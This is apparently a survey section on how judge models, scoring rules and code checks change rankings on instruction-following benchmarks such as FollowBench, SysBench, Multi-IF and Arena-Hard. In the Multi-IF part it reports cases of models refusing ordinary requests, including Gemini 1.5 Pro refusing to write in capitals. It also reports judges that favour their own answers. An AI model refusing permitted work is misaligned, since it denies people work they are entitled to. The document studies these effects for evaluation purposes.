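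A soft-rate gap of 0.1 points is effectively a tie, because the standard deviation of the soft rate was between 0.2 and 1.5 points when Yoon and colleagues ran FollowBench three times per model. The reversal between LLaMA2-Chat-13B and Qwen-Chat-14B is clearer, with LLaMA2 1.9 points ahead on the hard rate and 0.9 behind on the soft rate. Across all 13 models, the two rates order four of the 78 pairs differently, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.90. None of these four pairs includes a top-three model.

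Consistent satisfaction levels can differ more from the other two scores because they ignore any success after the first failure. These later successes are common. When GPT-4 failed a level, it failed every harder level only 42% of the time. ChatGLM3-6B ranks last on both of the other scores but beats Qwen-Chat-7B and Baichuan2-Chat-7B on consistent levels, probably because it did better than both at level 1.

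Strict metrics also magnify the judge's mistakes, as the lowest-turn rule does in MT-Bench-101. If a judge does all the grading, passes 98% of satisfied constraints and makes its mistakes independently, a candidate that satisfies every constraint would get a soft rate of 98%, a hard rate of 94% and 4.4 consistent levels. With a stricter judge that passes 95%, the same candidate would get 95%, 86% and 3.6 levels. The difference of about 0.8 levels is twice the published gap between GPT-4 (3.3) and GPT-3.5 (2.9). A paper that switches judges could therefore report a large change in consistent levels that comes only from the judge.

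### The original judge is no longer available

Not all later papers kept the original judge. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (Jiang, 2025), the doctoral thesis of FollowBench's first author, still uses it, GPT-4-Preview-1106. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (Tencent's UTU Team, 2025) uses the open model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct for all grading that needs a judge, so that the methods it compares are graded alike.

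The original judge is no longer available through OpenAI's standard service. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page listed the model twice, with shutdown dates of 26 March and 23 October 2026. In the OpenAI forum thread *Deprecation notice*, a user pointed out the double entry and wrote that the model had already gone in March. Both dates have passed, and by November 2026 OpenAI no longer listed the model among its upcoming shutdowns. OpenAI may sell dedicated access to a retired model in some cases, but a benchmark that anyone should be able to rerun cannot depend on that.

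There is no obvious successor either. OpenAI first recommended GPT-5 or GPT-4.1, and later GPT-5.5. It plans to shut down GPT-5 in December 2026 and GPT-4.1 in January 2027, so a team that followed the first recommendation would soon have to change judges again. GPT-4.1 is also the judge in the 2026 rerun of MT-Bench-101.

A judge model can change without the user choosing a new one. Microsoft announced on its *model retirements* page that it would upgrade GPT-4-Preview-1106 on Azure to a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, starting no earlier than March 2025. The automation platform Make sends requests for the old model to GPT-4.1, but its menus may still show the old name, according to its *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026*. Anyone who copied the old name from such a menu into a paper would report the wrong judge.

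### Comparing new scores with published ones

As with the reruns of MT-Bench-101, having to substitute another judge mainly harms comparisons with published scores. The UTU Team gives Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a FollowBench score of 75.03, while the original paper reports a hard satisfaction rate of 73.4% for GPT-4. These scores don't show that the small model follows instructions better than GPT-4 did, because the judges differ and the UTU Team's number combines all three metrics over the English and Chinese versions of the benchmark. Papers also emphasise different metrics. *IFDECORATOR* (2025), which presents a training method for instruction following, gives its detailed results in consistent satisfaction levels.

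Even judges from the same developer can grade quite differently. On *MIA-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of instructions about images, GPT-4o's total score ranged from about 0.81 to 0.91 with four OpenAI models as judges, although three of the four judges gave scores within about 0.01 of one another. A shift that large (10 points) on FollowBench's open-ended half would move the overall score by roughly 5 points. In the original ranking by hard satisfaction rate, the fourth- to eighth-place models are within 5.2 points of one another, so the choice of judge could determine where a newly tested model ranks in that group.

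No published study appears to have graded the same FollowBench answers with two judges and compared the rankings, so it is unknown whether a different judge would change the original order. Regrading the stored answers of all 13 models with a current judge would test this. If nobody kept those answers, the 11 open models could generate new ones, but GPT-4-Preview-1106 and the version of GPT-3.5 that came second could not, because OpenAI scheduled both for shutdown on dates that have now passed.

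Nobody can update or withdraw an open judge, which is partly why Bai and colleagues recommended Qwen-72B-Chat. *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark for flattery and undue agreement in conversations, uses the open model GLM-5.3-Flash for the same reason. It also includes 1,000 conversations graded by its judges, which others can use to calibrate a replacement. The paper warns that its prompts were written for particular judges, and that another model using them may agree less well with human graders. The same applies to FollowBench, so a team that keeps the prompt but changes the judge needs a new comparison with human graders.

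If a judge model becomes unavailable partway through a study, researchers can report its verdicts separately. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), a study of judges for programming and customer-service agents, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped returning verdicts after 7,653 of 8,750 programming cases. The researchers based their main analysis on the other three judges, which all graded the same 8,743 cases. They reported Claude's results only in a separate comparison on the cases that all four judges had graded, and did not use another model under Claude's name to fill in the missing verdicts.

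## SysBench: checklist verdicts and all-or-nothing scores

In FollowBench, the judge must identify which constraints an instruction added. *SysBench* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the judge a checklist for each answer that human annotators prepared in advance, which leaves the judge less room to decide what counts. The order of the top two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo, still depends on which judge applies the checklist and on how the benchmark turns the judge's verdicts into a score.

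### Five turns under one system message

A system message is text that a developer places before a conversation to set the model's role and rules. SysBench contains 500 system messages with five user turns each, so every candidate gives 2,500 answers. Each turn has 2.38 constraints on average. The constraints fall into six types: action (refuse any question about religion), content (end every reply with "Glad to help"), background, role (a spy named Alex), format, and style (a formal and academic tone).

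In 549 turns, which Qin and colleagues call misaligned, the user asks for something that conflicts with the system message. In one example, the system message describes a calculator that starts every reply with "Beep-beep", and the user asks for 1+1 without the "Beep-beep". The model should still include it. Later turns depend on earlier ones in 356 sessions, and the turns in the other 144 are independent. Unlike in MT-Bench-101, the history contains the candidate's own earlier replies, so one mistake can lead to another.

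Two copies of GPT-4o first generated a ten-round conversation for each system message, with one acting as the user and the other as the assistant, and a model drafted a checklist for each question. Working from these drafts, 21 trained annotators wrote the final five turns and their checklists, and five inspectors returned any work that wasn't good enough. The work took 18 days and more than 300 person-days.

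GPT-4o was also the judge, at temperature 0. Its prompt contains the system message, the earlier turns, the current question and answer, and the checklist. The prompt's instructions are to apply the checklist strictly, explain the reasoning, and then mark each numbered constraint Yes or No.

### From verdicts to three scores

Let sᵢⱼₖ be 1 if the judge passes constraint k in turn j of session i, and 0 if it doesn't. Let cᵢⱼ be the number of constraints in that turn, and let Tᵢⱼ be the product of the turn's verdicts, which is 1 only if every constraint passes. For m sessions of n turns each, the three scores are:

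constraint satisfaction rate = (1/(m·n)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/cᵢⱼ) · Σₖ sᵢⱼₖ

instruction satisfaction rate = (1/(m·n)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ

session stability rate = (1/(m·n)) · Σᵢ (Tᵢ₁ + Tᵢ₁·Tᵢ₂ + … + Tᵢ₁·Tᵢ₂·…·Tᵢₙ)

The constraint and instruction rates are FollowBench's soft and hard satisfaction rates applied to turns. The session rate is calculated like FollowBench's consistent satisfaction levels, then divided by the five turns in a session.

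In the calculator session, each turn has two constraints. The candidate answers turns one, two and five correctly, but omits the beep in turn three and gets the sum wrong in turn four. The table shows the candidate's scores with a perfect judge and with a judge that makes one mistake.

| Judge's verdicts | Constraint rate | Instruction rate | Session rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 80% | 60% | 40% |
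| Wrongly fails one constraint in turn 1 | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| Wrongly passes the missing beep in turn 3 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Wrongly fails one constraint in turn 5 | 70% | 40% | 40% |

Each mistake changes the constraint rate by 10 points and the instruction rate by 20. It changes the session rate by 0 to 40 points, because a failure in the first turn removes all credit for the session and one in the last turn may remove none.

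The weight of early turns also affects the published ranking. Mixtral-8x7B beats ERNIE-4 on the instruction rate, 37.6% to 33.8%, but ERNIE-4 has the higher session rate, 20.0% to 19.1%, because it does better in the opening turns. Across all 16 candidates, the constraint and instruction rates order four of the 120 pairs differently, for a Kendall's tau of 0.93. All four pairs are neighbours in the ranking, including the top two models.

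### How errors add up over a session

Two experts checked the judge, GPT-4o, on 20 randomly chosen system messages, with 100 answers and 224 constraints. GPT-4o agreed with them on all but six constraints, or 97.3%. The six errors fell in six different turns, so all of its verdicts matched the experts' in 94% of turns.

The level at which a paper measures agreement makes a large difference. In the version of October 2024, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported only that GPT-4o was over 94% consistent with humans, without saying whether that applied to constraints or turns. If every verdict is right with the same probability a, and errors are independent, all c verdicts in a turn are right with probability a^c, and all verdicts in a five-turn session with probability a^(5c). For c = 2.38, this gives:

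| Accuracy per verdict | Whole turn correct | Whole session correct |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 89% |
| 97.3% | 94% | 72% |
| 94% | 86% | 48% |

The later figures suggest that the judge makes at least one mistake in just over a quarter of sessions. A reader who took 94% to be the accuracy per verdict would conclude that it does so in most sessions.

The independence assumption is doubtful because many rules apply in every turn, and a judge that misreads a rule once may misread it again. Repeated mistakes would be concentrated in fewer sessions, leaving more sessions without errors. In the experts' sample, the six faulty turns must lie in between two and six of the 20 sessions, so 70% to 90% of those sessions had no errors. The calculated 72% is near the low end of that range. Six errors are also too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 1% to 6%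 of verdicts, and at those extremes the judge would grade about 89% or 49% of sessions without error.

Some wrong verdicts have no effect on the stricter scores. If an answer breaks two constraints and the judge wrongly marks one as satisfied, the turn still fails. After the first failed turn, no later verdict can change the session rate.

This protection is uneven, and it can reverse a ranking even if the judge treats all candidates alike. For scores that count constraints one by one, equal error rates preserve the order of the candidates, but all-or-nothing scores offer no such guarantee. Suppose every turn has two constraints. Model X satisfies both in 76% of turns and breaks both in the rest, while model Y satisfies both in 75% and breaks just one in the rest. X is truly ahead by a point on the instruction rate. Now let a judge pass 98% of satisfied constraints and 10% of violated ones,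 for both models:

X: 0.76 · 0.98² + 0.24 · 0.10² = 73.2%

Y: 0.75 · 0.98² + 0.25 · 0.98 · 0.10 = 74.5%

Y now leads by more than a point because the judge has to miss only one violation to pass one of Y's failed turns, but two to pass one of X's. A lenient judge therefore favors candidates whose failed turns contain few violations.

### GPT-4o against GPT-4-Turbo

The top four models got these scores with GPT-4o as judge:

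| Candidate model | Constraint rate | Instruction rate | Session rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.1% | 76.4% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 86.5% | 76.6% | 53.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.0% | 74.1% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80.4% | 66.2% | 42.8% |

GPT-4o leads GPT-4-Turbo on constraints and sessions but trails on instructions. The two models differ in the same way as Y and X, but by less. GPT-4-Turbo fails slightly fewer turns, but when it fails one, it breaks 58% of that turn's constraints on average, compared with 55% for GPT-4o.

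The 0.2-point gap on the instruction rate amounts to about five turns out of 2,500, because two larger differences nearly cancel. GPT-4o fully complied in about 23 more of the turns where the user's request fits the system message, while GPT-4-Turbo fully complied in 28 more of the misaligned turns. Misaligned turns make up 22% of the benchmark. If they had made up less than 19% and both models had kept the same success rates, GPT-4o would have come first on this score too.

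A lead of five turns is also well within the judge's margin of error. The experts' check suggests that GPT-4o misjudges up to 6% of turns, or up to 150 per model. Even if those mistakes were random and equally likely in both directions, they would typically change the gap between two models by up to 17 turns. *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which shares many authors with SysBench, called two training methods comparable although their SysBench results differed by 0.5 points.

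GPT-4o leads on the session rate, staying fully compliant for an average of 2.72 turns, against 2.66 for GPT-4-Turbo. The lead comes entirely from sessions in which later turns depend on earlier ones. In the 144 sessions with independent turns, GPT-4-Turbo leads, with turn-by-turn results averaging 50.7% against 48.9% for GPT-4o. The published table hides this reversal because its column for these sessions repeats the overall session rates, apparently by mistake.

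### Four judges for the top four models

The version of October 2024 reported no second judge, so readers could not rule out that GPT-4o came first on two scores because it was grading itself. The published version adds three more judges for the top four candidates. It gives only the constraint rate:

| Judge | GPT-4o as candidate | GPT-4-Turbo as candidate | Claude 3 Opus as candidate | Qwen2.5-72B as candidate |
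|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.1% | 86.5% | 85.0% | 80.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 87.5% | 87.4% | 85.3% | 81.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.7% | 86.9% | 86.7% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.2% | 90.2% | 89.6% | 87.0% |

The order of the models changes slightly with the judge, although Qin and colleagues conclude that it stays the same. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge, GPT-4-Turbo moves ahead of GPT-4o, and Claude 3 Opus ties with GPT-4o. With Qwen2.5-72B as judge, the top two tie. Qwen2.5-72B comes last with every judge, including itself. Claude 3 Opus's score varies by 1.7 points among the three proprietary judges, which Qin and colleagues say differ by no more than 1%.

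GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4-Turbo is largest, at 0.6 points, when GPT-4o is the judge. It falls to 0.1 with GPT-4-Turbo as judge and to −0.2 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Self-preference would produce this pattern, but the effect is small. The 0.8-point difference between the highest and lowest figures corresponds to roughly 48 of the 5,950 or so constraints, and how much of it is noise is unclear without rerunning each judge. Setting the temperature to 0 does not rule out noise, since Ayyagari saw verdicts change between runs at that setting.

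Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores hint more strongly at family preference. It scored Claude 3 Opus 1.7 points higher than GPT-4o did, while its scores for the other three candidates were within 0.4 points of GPT-4o's. However, the two OpenAI judges may instead have been too hard on Claude's answers. The experts' check cannot show which explanation is right, because all 100 answers in it came from GPT-4o.

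Qwen2.5-72B is a more lenient judge than the others. It raised every candidate's score, and the gap between first and last place shrank from 6.7 points with GPT-4o as judge to 3.2. Its own score rose most, by 6.6 points, but its responses also had the most violations that a lenient judge could miss. A straight line fitted to its scores for the other three models predicts about 88.2% for its own, and it gave itself 87.0%. Three data points are a weak basis for a prediction, but these scores show no sign that it favored itself.

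The regrading by three additional judges has no available instruction or session rates, the two scores that magnify a judge's mistakes, so the reversal between GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo on the instruction rate remains untested. Only one judge scored the other 12 candidates. Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen2-72B and GLM-4, in fourth to sixth place, are within 1.5 points of one another on the constraint rate, which is less than the change in Claude 3 Opus's score.

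### What a checklist leaves to the judge

Human-written checklists are useful because they remove the first and vaguest part of the judge's task, which is deciding which constraints apply to a turn, whether a request conflicts with the system message, and what the model should do if it does. For the calculator, the judge checks whether the answer gets 1+1 right and whether it starts with "Beep-beep". Two competent judges should rarely disagree about either.

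The agreement figures are consistent with this argument but don't prove it. GPT-4o matched the experts on whole turns in 94% of cases, while an earlier GPT-4 matched FollowBench's experts on whole answers in 88%. But the judge models, tasks and candidates all differ, and with about 100 cases each, a gap of 6 points could be chance. A proper test would have the same judge grade the same answers with and without the checklist, and Qin and colleagues report no such experiment. Their four-judge comparison does show that judges can still be lenient when using checklists, because Qwen2.5-72B passed more constraints than the other judges did with the same lists.

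Style constraints leave a judge room for interpretation. One system message sets up a policy adviser who must refuse questions about tax evasion in a serious tone. The annotators' model answer says that it "must point out seriously" that tax evasion is illegal, and then declines. A judge could accept a flat, polite refusal as serious enough or fail it for sounding routine, and the checklist does not settle which is right. Even a content constraint can need interpretation. The same adviser must include a set sentence about labour law, and in the English translation of the model answer, that sentence begins with two extra words, "In China", which a strict judge might fail.

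Thirteen of the 16 candidates score lower on style than on constraints overall, which is evidence against GPT-4o simply being lenient when it judges vague style items. The lower scores do not show that its verdicts are correct or that another judge would agree with them. The candidates GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo are only 0.6 points apart on style, so slightly different verdicts from another judge could reverse their order.

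Role constraints show the opposite pattern. Every candidate scores higher on them than overall, and weak models score much higher. Qwen2-7B, for example, satisfies 81.0% of role constraints but 47.0% of all constraints. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the models' abilities, but the judge could equally be passing any answer that doesn't openly break character. The published results don't separate the two explanations.

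GPT-4o's largest lead over GPT-4-Turbo is also on role constraints, at 93.5% to 87.5%. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 168 role constraints, so the lead would be ten verdicts. A random sample of 224 constraints would include about six on roles, so the experts' check provides almost no evidence of how well GPT-4o grades them. A small extra set of human labels for role and style constraints would have tested the checklists where they are most likely to fail.

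### Scores from later users

Developers have continued to use SysBench for newer models, often reporting only the instruction rate. *GLM-4.5* (2025), the technical report on the model of that name, lists instruction rates between 77.4% and 83.3% for ten models. It says that GLM-4.5 surpasses GPT-4.1, with scores of 81.0% and 80.6%, a difference of about ten turns. Six of the ten models score within 1.6 points of one another. The report names GPT-4o as the judge for another benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, but names no judge for SysBench.

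Two developers' tables can even rank the same models in opposite orders. In the *GLM-4.5* report, Qwen3-235B leads DeepSeek R1 by 83.3% to 81.2%. On the model card for Tencent's *Hunyuan-A13B-Instruct*, also from 2025, DeepSeek R1 leads Qwen3 by 77.7 to 74.2. These tables don't establish that the judge caused the reversal, because the *GLM-4.5* report used the May 2025 update of DeepSeek R1, the card does not specify which version was tested, and the two teams may have run the models with different settings. The card also omits which judge was used and which of the three scores it reports, so it is unclear whether the numbers measure the same thing. *ImpRIF* (2026), which presents a method for training models on complex instructions, reports all three scores, so readers can check whether the choice of score changes the order.

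Newer benchmarks for agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) have adopted similar scores. *OctoBench* (2026) has a judge mark a checklist for each coding task and reports both the share of items passed and the share of tasks in which every applicable item passes. Conditional items count only if the agent's actions trigger them, so two agents can have checklists of different lengths for the same task. Under an all-or-nothing score, each additional item gives the judge another chance to fail a correct solution.

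*ARE-bench* (2026), which tests agents on research tasks, uses the same two scores and reports their mean and standard deviation over three rounds. Reporting SysBench results this way would have shown whether GPT-4-Turbo's five-turn lead was larger than the variation between runs. Finding the reversal under Claude 3.5 Sonnet would still have required a second judge.

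## Multi-IF: multi-turn instructions checked by code

*Multi-IF* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2024) ranked 14 models without a judge model. Short programs checked every answer in 4,501 three-turn conversations in eight languages, so changing the judge cannot affect the ranking. Changing the programs' rules or how the benchmark combines their results can still reorder the models.

Language models helped build the test. Multi-IF starts from the English prompts of IFEval. For each later turn, He et al. drew one of IFEval's constraint types at random and had Llama 3.1 405B write it as a user's request. The same model checked for contradictions between turns and translated the conversations into seven other languages. A language model also flagged sensitive content. Human reviewers checked the flagged prompts and the translations, and rewrote 15% of the translations.

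Llama 3.1 405B was also one of the models tested, and it tied for first place in the final turn. Requests in its own wording may have been easier for it to follow, but the scores are inconclusive. In English, the first turn comes from IFEval and Llama wrote the other two. From turn one to turn three, Llama's lead over GPT-4o grew from 3.3 points to 8.5, while its lead over OpenAI's o1-preview shrank from 5.1 to 1.3.

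### Checking a word limit

To check "use at most 80 words", a program counts the words in the answer and compares the total with 80. For a required keyword, it counts the matches in the text. The same answer always gets the same verdict, so test-retest disagreement is zero. Scores can still change when the candidates generate new answers. He et al. sampled most candidates' answers at a temperature of 0.6 and found that scores varied by 1–2% across low temperature settings.

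Simple rules also fail some answers that a person would accept. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced IFEval, gives the example of an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model bolds the sentence, the asterisks around it break the match. IFEval therefore has a strict check, which tests the answer as written, and a loose check, which passes the answer if any of eight versions complies. These are the original and every combination of three edits: removing bold and italic markers, removing the first line (often "Sure, here it is:") and removing the last line.

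Loose checking can only raise a score, and it misses some real violations. For example, a 95-word answer breaks an 80-word limit but passes the loose check if its last line contains 20 words, because removing that line leaves 75. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

Multi-IF calculates four accuracies and averages them:

final score = (constraint strict + conversation strict + constraint loose + conversation loose) / 4

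The constraint accuracies correspond to SysBench's constraint rate, although both papers call them "instruction-level". Under the conversation accuracies, the model gets credit only if it has followed every constraint from the first turn to the current one.

IFEval users report different numbers from the same test. GPT-4's four scores in the original paper range from 76.9% to 85.4% and average 81.3%. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports the average and calls this the standard protocol, while the evaluation tool EvalScope uses the strict score for whole prompts as its main metric. GPT-4's "IFEval score" would differ by 4.4 points between these two conventions.

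### Loose matching changes the winner

*Multi-IF* reports only the average of its four scores, which hides any difference between strict and loose rankings. *M-IFEval* (Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues, 2025) reports strict and loose scores separately for eight models, tested on new prompts in Spanish, French and Japanese and on the English IFEval. The table gives the percentage of constraints each model satisfied, with the three new languages averaged.

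| Candidate model | English, strict | English, loose | New languages, strict | New languages, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 86.7 | 89.1 | 86.6 | 88.6 |
| Claude Opus | 87.3 | 92.6 | 84.4 | 87.3 |
| Claude Sonnet | 88.1 | 93.0 | 84.2 | 91.5 |
| o1 Mini | 83.9 | 86.8 | 83.3 | 84.9 |
| GPT-4o | 88.6 | 91.2 | 82.7 | 86.2 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 86.0 | 88.7 | 78.9 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.0 | 88.0 | 76.7 | 79.9 |
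| Claude Haiku | 77.3 | 85.3 | 73.0 | 82.1 |

With strict matching, GPT-4o ranks first in English and o1 ranks first in the new languages, but with loose matching, Sonnet ranks first in both. In the new languages, four of the 28 pairs of models switch order between strict and loose matching, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.71. Loose matching raises Sonnet's score in those languages by 7.3 points and o1's by only 2.0, perhaps because Sonnet more often adds an introduction or bold type.

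The choice between strict and loose scores also affects the paper's main conclusion that no single model is best in every language. On strict scores, GPT-4o leads in English, o1 in Spanish and French, and Sonnet in Japanese. On loose scores, Sonnet leads in English, French and Japanese and ties with o1 in Spanish. Some of the strict leads are very small. Sonnet leads o1 in Japanese by three constraints out of 226.

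The constraints that Dussolle and colleagues wrote for a single language, such as avoiding the katakana script in Japanese, provide better evidence of differences between languages. On these, Sonnet beats o1 in Japanese by 70.5% to 61.4% with strict matching, but o1 leads in Spanish and French. On the Japanese constraints carried over from IFEval, o1 leads by 84.8% to 81.2%. A ranking for Japanese therefore depends on how many of its constraints are specific to Japanese.

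### Counting words in other languages

Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program must count them another way. Multi-IF recognises Chinese characters by their codes, apparently counting each character as a word, and counts punctuation marks and emojis as separate elements. The sentence 我喜欢图书馆。("I like libraries.") has three dictionary words, but six characters and a full stop. A maximum of 80 "words" is therefore much tighter than with dictionary words, and a minimum of 80 is much easier to reach, so counting characters favours candidates that write briefly.

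The paper does not compare rankings under different counting rules, but some gaps are small enough that the rule could change the order. In the final turn in Chinese, the third- to sixth-placed models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B) are within 0.9 points of one another. Dussolle and colleagues avoided the problem in Japanese by replacing the word limit with a character limit.

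Sentence counts have a similar weakness. Hindi sentences end with a vertical stroke, so a program that looks only for full stops would treat a whole Hindi paragraph as one sentence. Multi-IF's code accounts for this. Multi-IF reports that nearly all models did worst in Russian and attributes this to a lack of training data. A fault in the Russian checks could also lower the scores, and the paper describes human review of the prompts but not of the code's verdicts. Over all eight languages, o1-preview and Llama 3.1 405B tie for first at 70.7% in the final turn, but without Russian o1-preview would lead by 0.9 points.

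Even a rule that sounds exact can be ambiguous. One M-IFEval prompt allowed at most five accented Spanish words. Qwen2.5-32B's answer contained six, or five if the repeated "cómo" counts once, and the program marked it as a failure. In their explanation, Dussolle and colleagues count five but still say that is one too many.

### Combining the turns

Multi-IF scores each turn separately, so a leaderboard can rank models by their average score or by their last-turn score. Switching from the average to the last turn reverses the order of four of the 91 pairs of models and creates three ties. GPT-4o beats Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 73.3% to 71.9% on average but trails by 63.1% to 63.4% on the last turn. At the top of the ranking, o1-preview leads Llama 3.1 405B by 0.8 points on average but ties with it on the last turn. Harsher scoring rules don't necessarily cause more reversals, as the lowest-score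 rule in *UniDial-EvalKit* showed.

In longer conversations, the method of averaging can change which model leads. Jia, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *One Battle After Another*, let each conversation continue until the model had failed three turns in a row. Mistral-Large-3 satisfied every constraint in 49.7% of all turns, and Llama-4-Maverick in 48.2%. When the team averaged the rates for each conversation instead, Llama-4-Maverick led by 39.4% to 38.6%. Counting all turns together gives more weight to long conversations, which are the ones where a model did well. Neither lead is secure, because there were only 150 conversations.

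### What code cannot check

Zhou and colleagues left out requests such as "write with a funny tone" because nobody has a clear standard for deciding whether an answer complies. Code also cannot reliably check whether a model stays in a role or gives a relevant answer, so a ranking based on code covers only the constraints that code can check.

Even a refusal can pass such checks. In one Multi-IF conversation, the user asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to put its whole response in capital letters, and the model refused in capital letters, which satisfied the constraint. He and colleagues used o1-preview to look for unjustified refusals, and it flagged 357 of 4,501 responses. They then recalculated all the scores without those cases. In the final turn, Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 54.0% to 55.0%, which would move it from 13th to 11th place, and o1-preview itself went from a tie for first to a lead of 0.1 points.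 A language model's verdicts changed the order in this side analysis, but the published leaderboard does not use them.

The Arabic version of IFEval in *Jais 2* (2026) partly solves the problem by giving zero to any answer that is incoherent, very repetitive or in the wrong language, even if it satisfies the other constraints. However, a fluent refusal in Arabic could still get credit.

Human ratings of compliance can also differ from code checks on constraints chosen to be objective. *MMMT-IF* (Epstein, Yao and colleagues, 2024) added rules such as "start every sentence with the letter S" to long conversations about images. The share of rules that an answer followed, according to code, correlated at 0.60 with human ratings of how well it followed instructions. The raters may have missed violations or considered more than the rules, and the correlation alone doesn't show which. The team chose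 not to rely on a judge model for compliance partly because they found that it favoured its own answers.

Many benchmarks, including FollowBench, use code where they can and a judge for the rest. Jia and colleagues check nine groups of constraints with rules and three with a judge. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) uses GPT-4o-mini to score semantic, business and legal constraints from 0 to 10.

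### Code and judges on the same constraints

Studies that tried both code and a judge model support dividing the work this way. In *VerIF* (2025), each method had to pick which of two answers followed the instruction better. Code was more accurate on length, format and keywords, and the judge, QwQ-32B, was more accurate on style and content.

*OpenComputer* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate desktop software, had a program and a judge model grade the same 120 completed tasks with the same checklist, then compared both with human verdicts. The program agreed with the human annotators on 97.3% of checklist items, and the judge agreed with them on 92.2%. On whole tasks, the program agreed with the annotators on 113 of 120 and the judge on 95, which widened the gap from 5 percentage points to 15. But the judge worked only from screenshots, while the program could inspect the state of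 the software directly. Some of the gap therefore comes from the judge having less information rather than from how well it applied the checklist.

*VAmoS Part Deux* (2026) tested voice agents and compared a judge's verdicts with those of code on 88 calls. The judge agreed with the code on 76 calls when it worked from assertions written in prose, and on 85 when it got explicit checks and the evidence relevant to each. Both the wording and the evidence changed, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The code was sometimes wrong when the two disagreed. It misread spoken postal codes and confused the number of instalments with the length of a loan. Language-model judges also made mistakes, including overlooking a clause and giving a verdict that contradicted the evidence they had quoted.

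Code and a judge model can agree almost completely on written answers with simple constraints. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports 100% agreement on 300 sampled checks, which is consistent with a true disagreement rate of up to about 1%. The paper also lists many cases in which its checking code fails for a known reason. For example, when an answer had five sentences and a code block, the checker split the block at its full stops and counted eight sentences. A sample of 300 can easily miss faults that occur only in unusual formats.

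Such faults also affect studies that test judges against code, such as Pombal and colleagues' study of self-preference. If the code wrongly fails an answer, a judge that correctly passes it appears to be wrong.

Older judges were poor at counting. In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023), GPT-4 did little better than guessing, and sometimes worse, on constraints such as "exactly 23 words". *IF-RewardBench* (2026) reports that newer judges tend to do better on numbers and format than on style and situation. Code can therefore check the constraints that newer judges already handle most reliably, but it helps little with those they handle least reliably.

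Letting a language model run the code introduces another kind of error. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) describes a system in which GPT-4.1 sends each answer to the appropriate program. The system wrongly marked 23 answers as compliant. In each case, GPT-4.1 had altered the text while copying it, so the program checked a compliant version the candidate never wrote. Multi-IF avoids this risk because its code checks the stored answer directly.

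## Arena-Hard and LLMBar: one judge under different instructions

Unlike a code-based check, a judge model can give the same answer a different verdict when someone rewords its prompt, and sometimes even when nothing has changed. Researchers have measured both effects on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and LLMBar. On Arena-Hard, one model lost its lead over another when the judge was told to reply with only a verdict, while rewriting the criteria barely changed the score.

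### Win rates and known answers

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) introduced Arena-Hard in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. It contains 500 demanding prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on the answers of two anonymous models. The researchers sorted 200,000 prompts into 4,000 topics and had GPT-4-Turbo score each prompt on seven qualities, such as whether it is specific or needs specialist knowledge. After discarding low-scoring prompts and topics, they took two prompts from each of 250 topics.

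The judge compares a candidate's answer with that of a fixed baseline model. The judge first writes its own answer to the prompt, then picks one of five verdicts, ranging from the first answer being much better to the second being much better. Each of the 500 comparisons runs twice, with the answers swapped the second time, so a candidate gets 1,000 verdicts. A statistical model turns these into an estimated win rate against the baseline. The choice of judge affects the resulting ranking. Over 20 models, the rank correlation with human votes was 0.93 with GPT-4-Turbo as judge and 0.71 with Llama 3 70B.

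Arena-Hard measures general helpfulness as well as adherence to instructions. Under its judge prompt, following instructions is part of being helpful, but the prompt also lists relevance, concision, creativity and missing information, so a candidate can gain points without obeying any more constraints. When Li and colleagues told Llama 3.1 70B to answer in more detail, its score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. After they adjusted for length and formatting, the detailed version scored lower than the ordinary one, at 39.8 versus 41.7.

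LLMBar, which Zeng, Yu and colleagues built for *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, tests judges instead of candidates. It contains 419 instructions, each with one answer that follows the instruction and one that doesn't. One instruction asks for the surface area of a cube with side length 4. The better answer is "96", while the worse one explains the general formula and never gives the number. In 319 of the pairs, which the team calls adversarial, the worse answer often looks more polished or thorough, so these pairs test whether a judge is lenient toward fluent answers that don't follow the instruction. Two experts agreed on the better answer in 94% of 80 sampled pairs, which provides a fairly firm standard for marking a judge's verdict right or wrong.

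### Eight judge prompts on the same answers

In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Louise Yorke used the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard 2.0, about half of them on coding and half on mathematics, with one stored pair of answers to each. The candidate was GPT-4.1 mini and the baseline was o3-mini. Yorke chose this pair because its published result is close to 50%, which makes a change of winner easier to see. The judge was the version of GPT-4.1 dated 14 April 2025, at temperature 0. Its instructions varied in three ways, which gave eight setups:

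- The criteria were either Arena-Hard's own or a version that puts technical accuracy above helpfulness.
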